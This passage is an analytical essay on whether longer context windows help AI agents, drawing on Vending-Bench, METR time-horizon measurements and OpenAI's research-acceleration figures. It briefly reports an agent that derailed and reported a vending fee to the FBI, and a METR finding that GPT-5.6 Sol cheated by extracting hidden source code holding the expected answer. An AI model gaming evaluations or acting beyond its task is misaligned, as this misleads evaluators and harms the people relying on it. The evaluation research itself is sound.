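The cheapest of these options depends partly on the form of attention. Epoch AI argues that keeping more history in context could be worthwhile if serving costs grow in proportion to context length, whereas quadratic growth favours external memory and aggressive compaction. That fits OpenAI's choice to compact earlier, since its models slow down more steeply on long prompts.

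### What happened when agents got more memory

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models stay coherent over a long but simple job. Each model ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It had to email suppliers, set prices and tell a subagent when to restock. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and used about 25 million tokens. The model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes in a scratchpad and two kinds of database.

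Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average over five runs, well above the $844 of the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that derailed. Typically, the agent assumed on the morning of a delivery date that the order had already arrived, when it was due later that day. Its attempt to restock failed, and it turned to irrelevant actions when it only had to wait. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

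Epoch AI correctly cites these failures as evidence that models can lose coherence well before their windows are full. But the windows could not have filled, because the models saw only 30,000 tokens at a time and could accept between 100,000 and 2 million. The 25 million tokens per run are mostly the same text, sent again with each call. Sonnet filled its 30,000 tokens after 51 simulated days and ran for about 124, so at that pace its entire history would have come to roughly 73,000 tokens, which would have fitted into its window.

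Backlund and Petersson varied the memory for one model, GPT-4o mini, which did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 30,000. This direct comparison favours the shorter history, but it rests on five runs per setting of a small model from 2024, in a test where results varied enormously from run to run.

They also compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day it stopped selling. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167, which they took as evidence against a growing input as the sole cause. That low figure depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days but didn't fill its memory until day 111. Without it, the correlation is 0.81. Even that doesn't prove that full memory caused the models to stop selling, because a model that lets many days pass between messages will reach both events later.

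The run records are more informative than the correlation. The agent's most common mistake was misreading a delivery email it had just received, which more memory wouldn't have prevented. Later failures are harder to explain because the oldest messages dropped out of view once the memory was full, so a model that failed on day 100 may have lost something it needed.

Newer models do much better at this kind of business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. In a competitive version with three models running rival machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The versions differ too much to compare this figure directly with the $2,218. As *AutoVend* (2026) observes, a final balance is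 also little help in explaining why an agent did well. Better memory, better judgement about deliveries and harder bargaining can all raise it.

Other comparisons with a full history are scarce. In the tests of recursive language models, compaction did about as well on OOLong as reading the full text, although the text fit in GPT-5's window. Those tests involved reading documents, and an agent's own history may be different because it contains the agent's earlier mistakes. In the running-sum experiments, models without written reasoning made more errors after seeing their own. Epoch AI notes that users often start a new chat for the same reason. A summary can leave out the mistakes, but an agent that forgets a failed approach may try it again.

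Settling this would require running one current model on a set of tasks with histories of 500,000 to 900,000 tokens, once with the full history, once with compaction at 100,000 tokens, and once with notes. Half the tasks should depend on a detail from the beginning. If the full history did better only on that half, long windows would be useful mainly to protect against bad summaries.

### Time horizons as a check

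METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured the length of task that agents can complete since 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and their successful attempts determine its length. METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

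P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where k measures how steeply success falls with length, and h is the 50% horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task is for a person. An agent with a horizon of two hours usually works for much less than two hours.

If longer windows were essential for longer tasks, horizons should have stalled when windows did. METR (2026) gives horizons for four models that all had windows of 200,000 tokens:

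| Model | Release | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 58–170 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The time horizon grew about fivefold in nine months, with no change in the length of the context window. METR later corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent values by up to about a fifth, but the increase is still at least fourfold. Across all models, METR estimated that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. On its older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

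The trend continued into 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, 16 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the leading models' context windows stayed near 1 million tokens. By Epoch AI's arithmetic, 16 hours of screen work would take up 29 million tokens. METR's agents need far fewer because they work mostly with text, often write a program in one go, and look up fewer things than a person would.

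In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If these third-hand figures are right, a model with a context window of 1.05 million tokens can do work that would take up 72 million tokens as a screen recording.

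So windows of about a million tokens have not yet prevented agents from completing longer tasks of this kind. It is less certain whether longer windows would have helped.

Effective context lengths grew during these years even where the windows didn't. Memory may therefore have been a limit all along, which developers eased by making models use the same window more accurately.

A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its tools and manages its history. A good one can compensate for a short context window, and METR chooses a suitable setup for each model. When METR moved to different software and repeated its old tests, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. These differences could be partly noise, and they are small compared with a fivefold increase. METR compared two general setups, so the result doesn't show how much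 compaction or notes contributed.

METR writes self-contained tasks that a newcomer can do without knowing the company or the code base, so an employee's most valuable memories don't help. It compares the horizon to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do. But METR excludes long tasks that split into independent pieces, such as a thousand separate one-hour problems. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem, so an agent still has to remember what it has tried.

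The task set that METR introduced in January 2026 has too few hard tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of those and estimated the rest. METR calls any horizon above 16 hours on this set unreliable.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same kind of agent. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such cases.

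AI agents appear to do less well on work inside AI companies than on METR's benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon on this work was thus probably no more than a few hours, compared with a reported working week on METR's tasks. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

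Missing memory could account for part of that gap. An agent with a fresh context lacks background that a researcher at OpenAI has, such as why a colleague abandoned a method last spring. But real tasks also have vaguer goals and less reliable ways of checking the result. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models, which suggests that a task's difficulty depends on more than its length.

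A company could test how much memory matters by giving half its agents several months of a project's messages, code changes and experiment logs, and the other half only the task description. With today's context windows, it would have to select or summarise the records. If the agents with records did much better, and kept improving as they received more, that would be the first solid reason to want windows of 10 million tokens.
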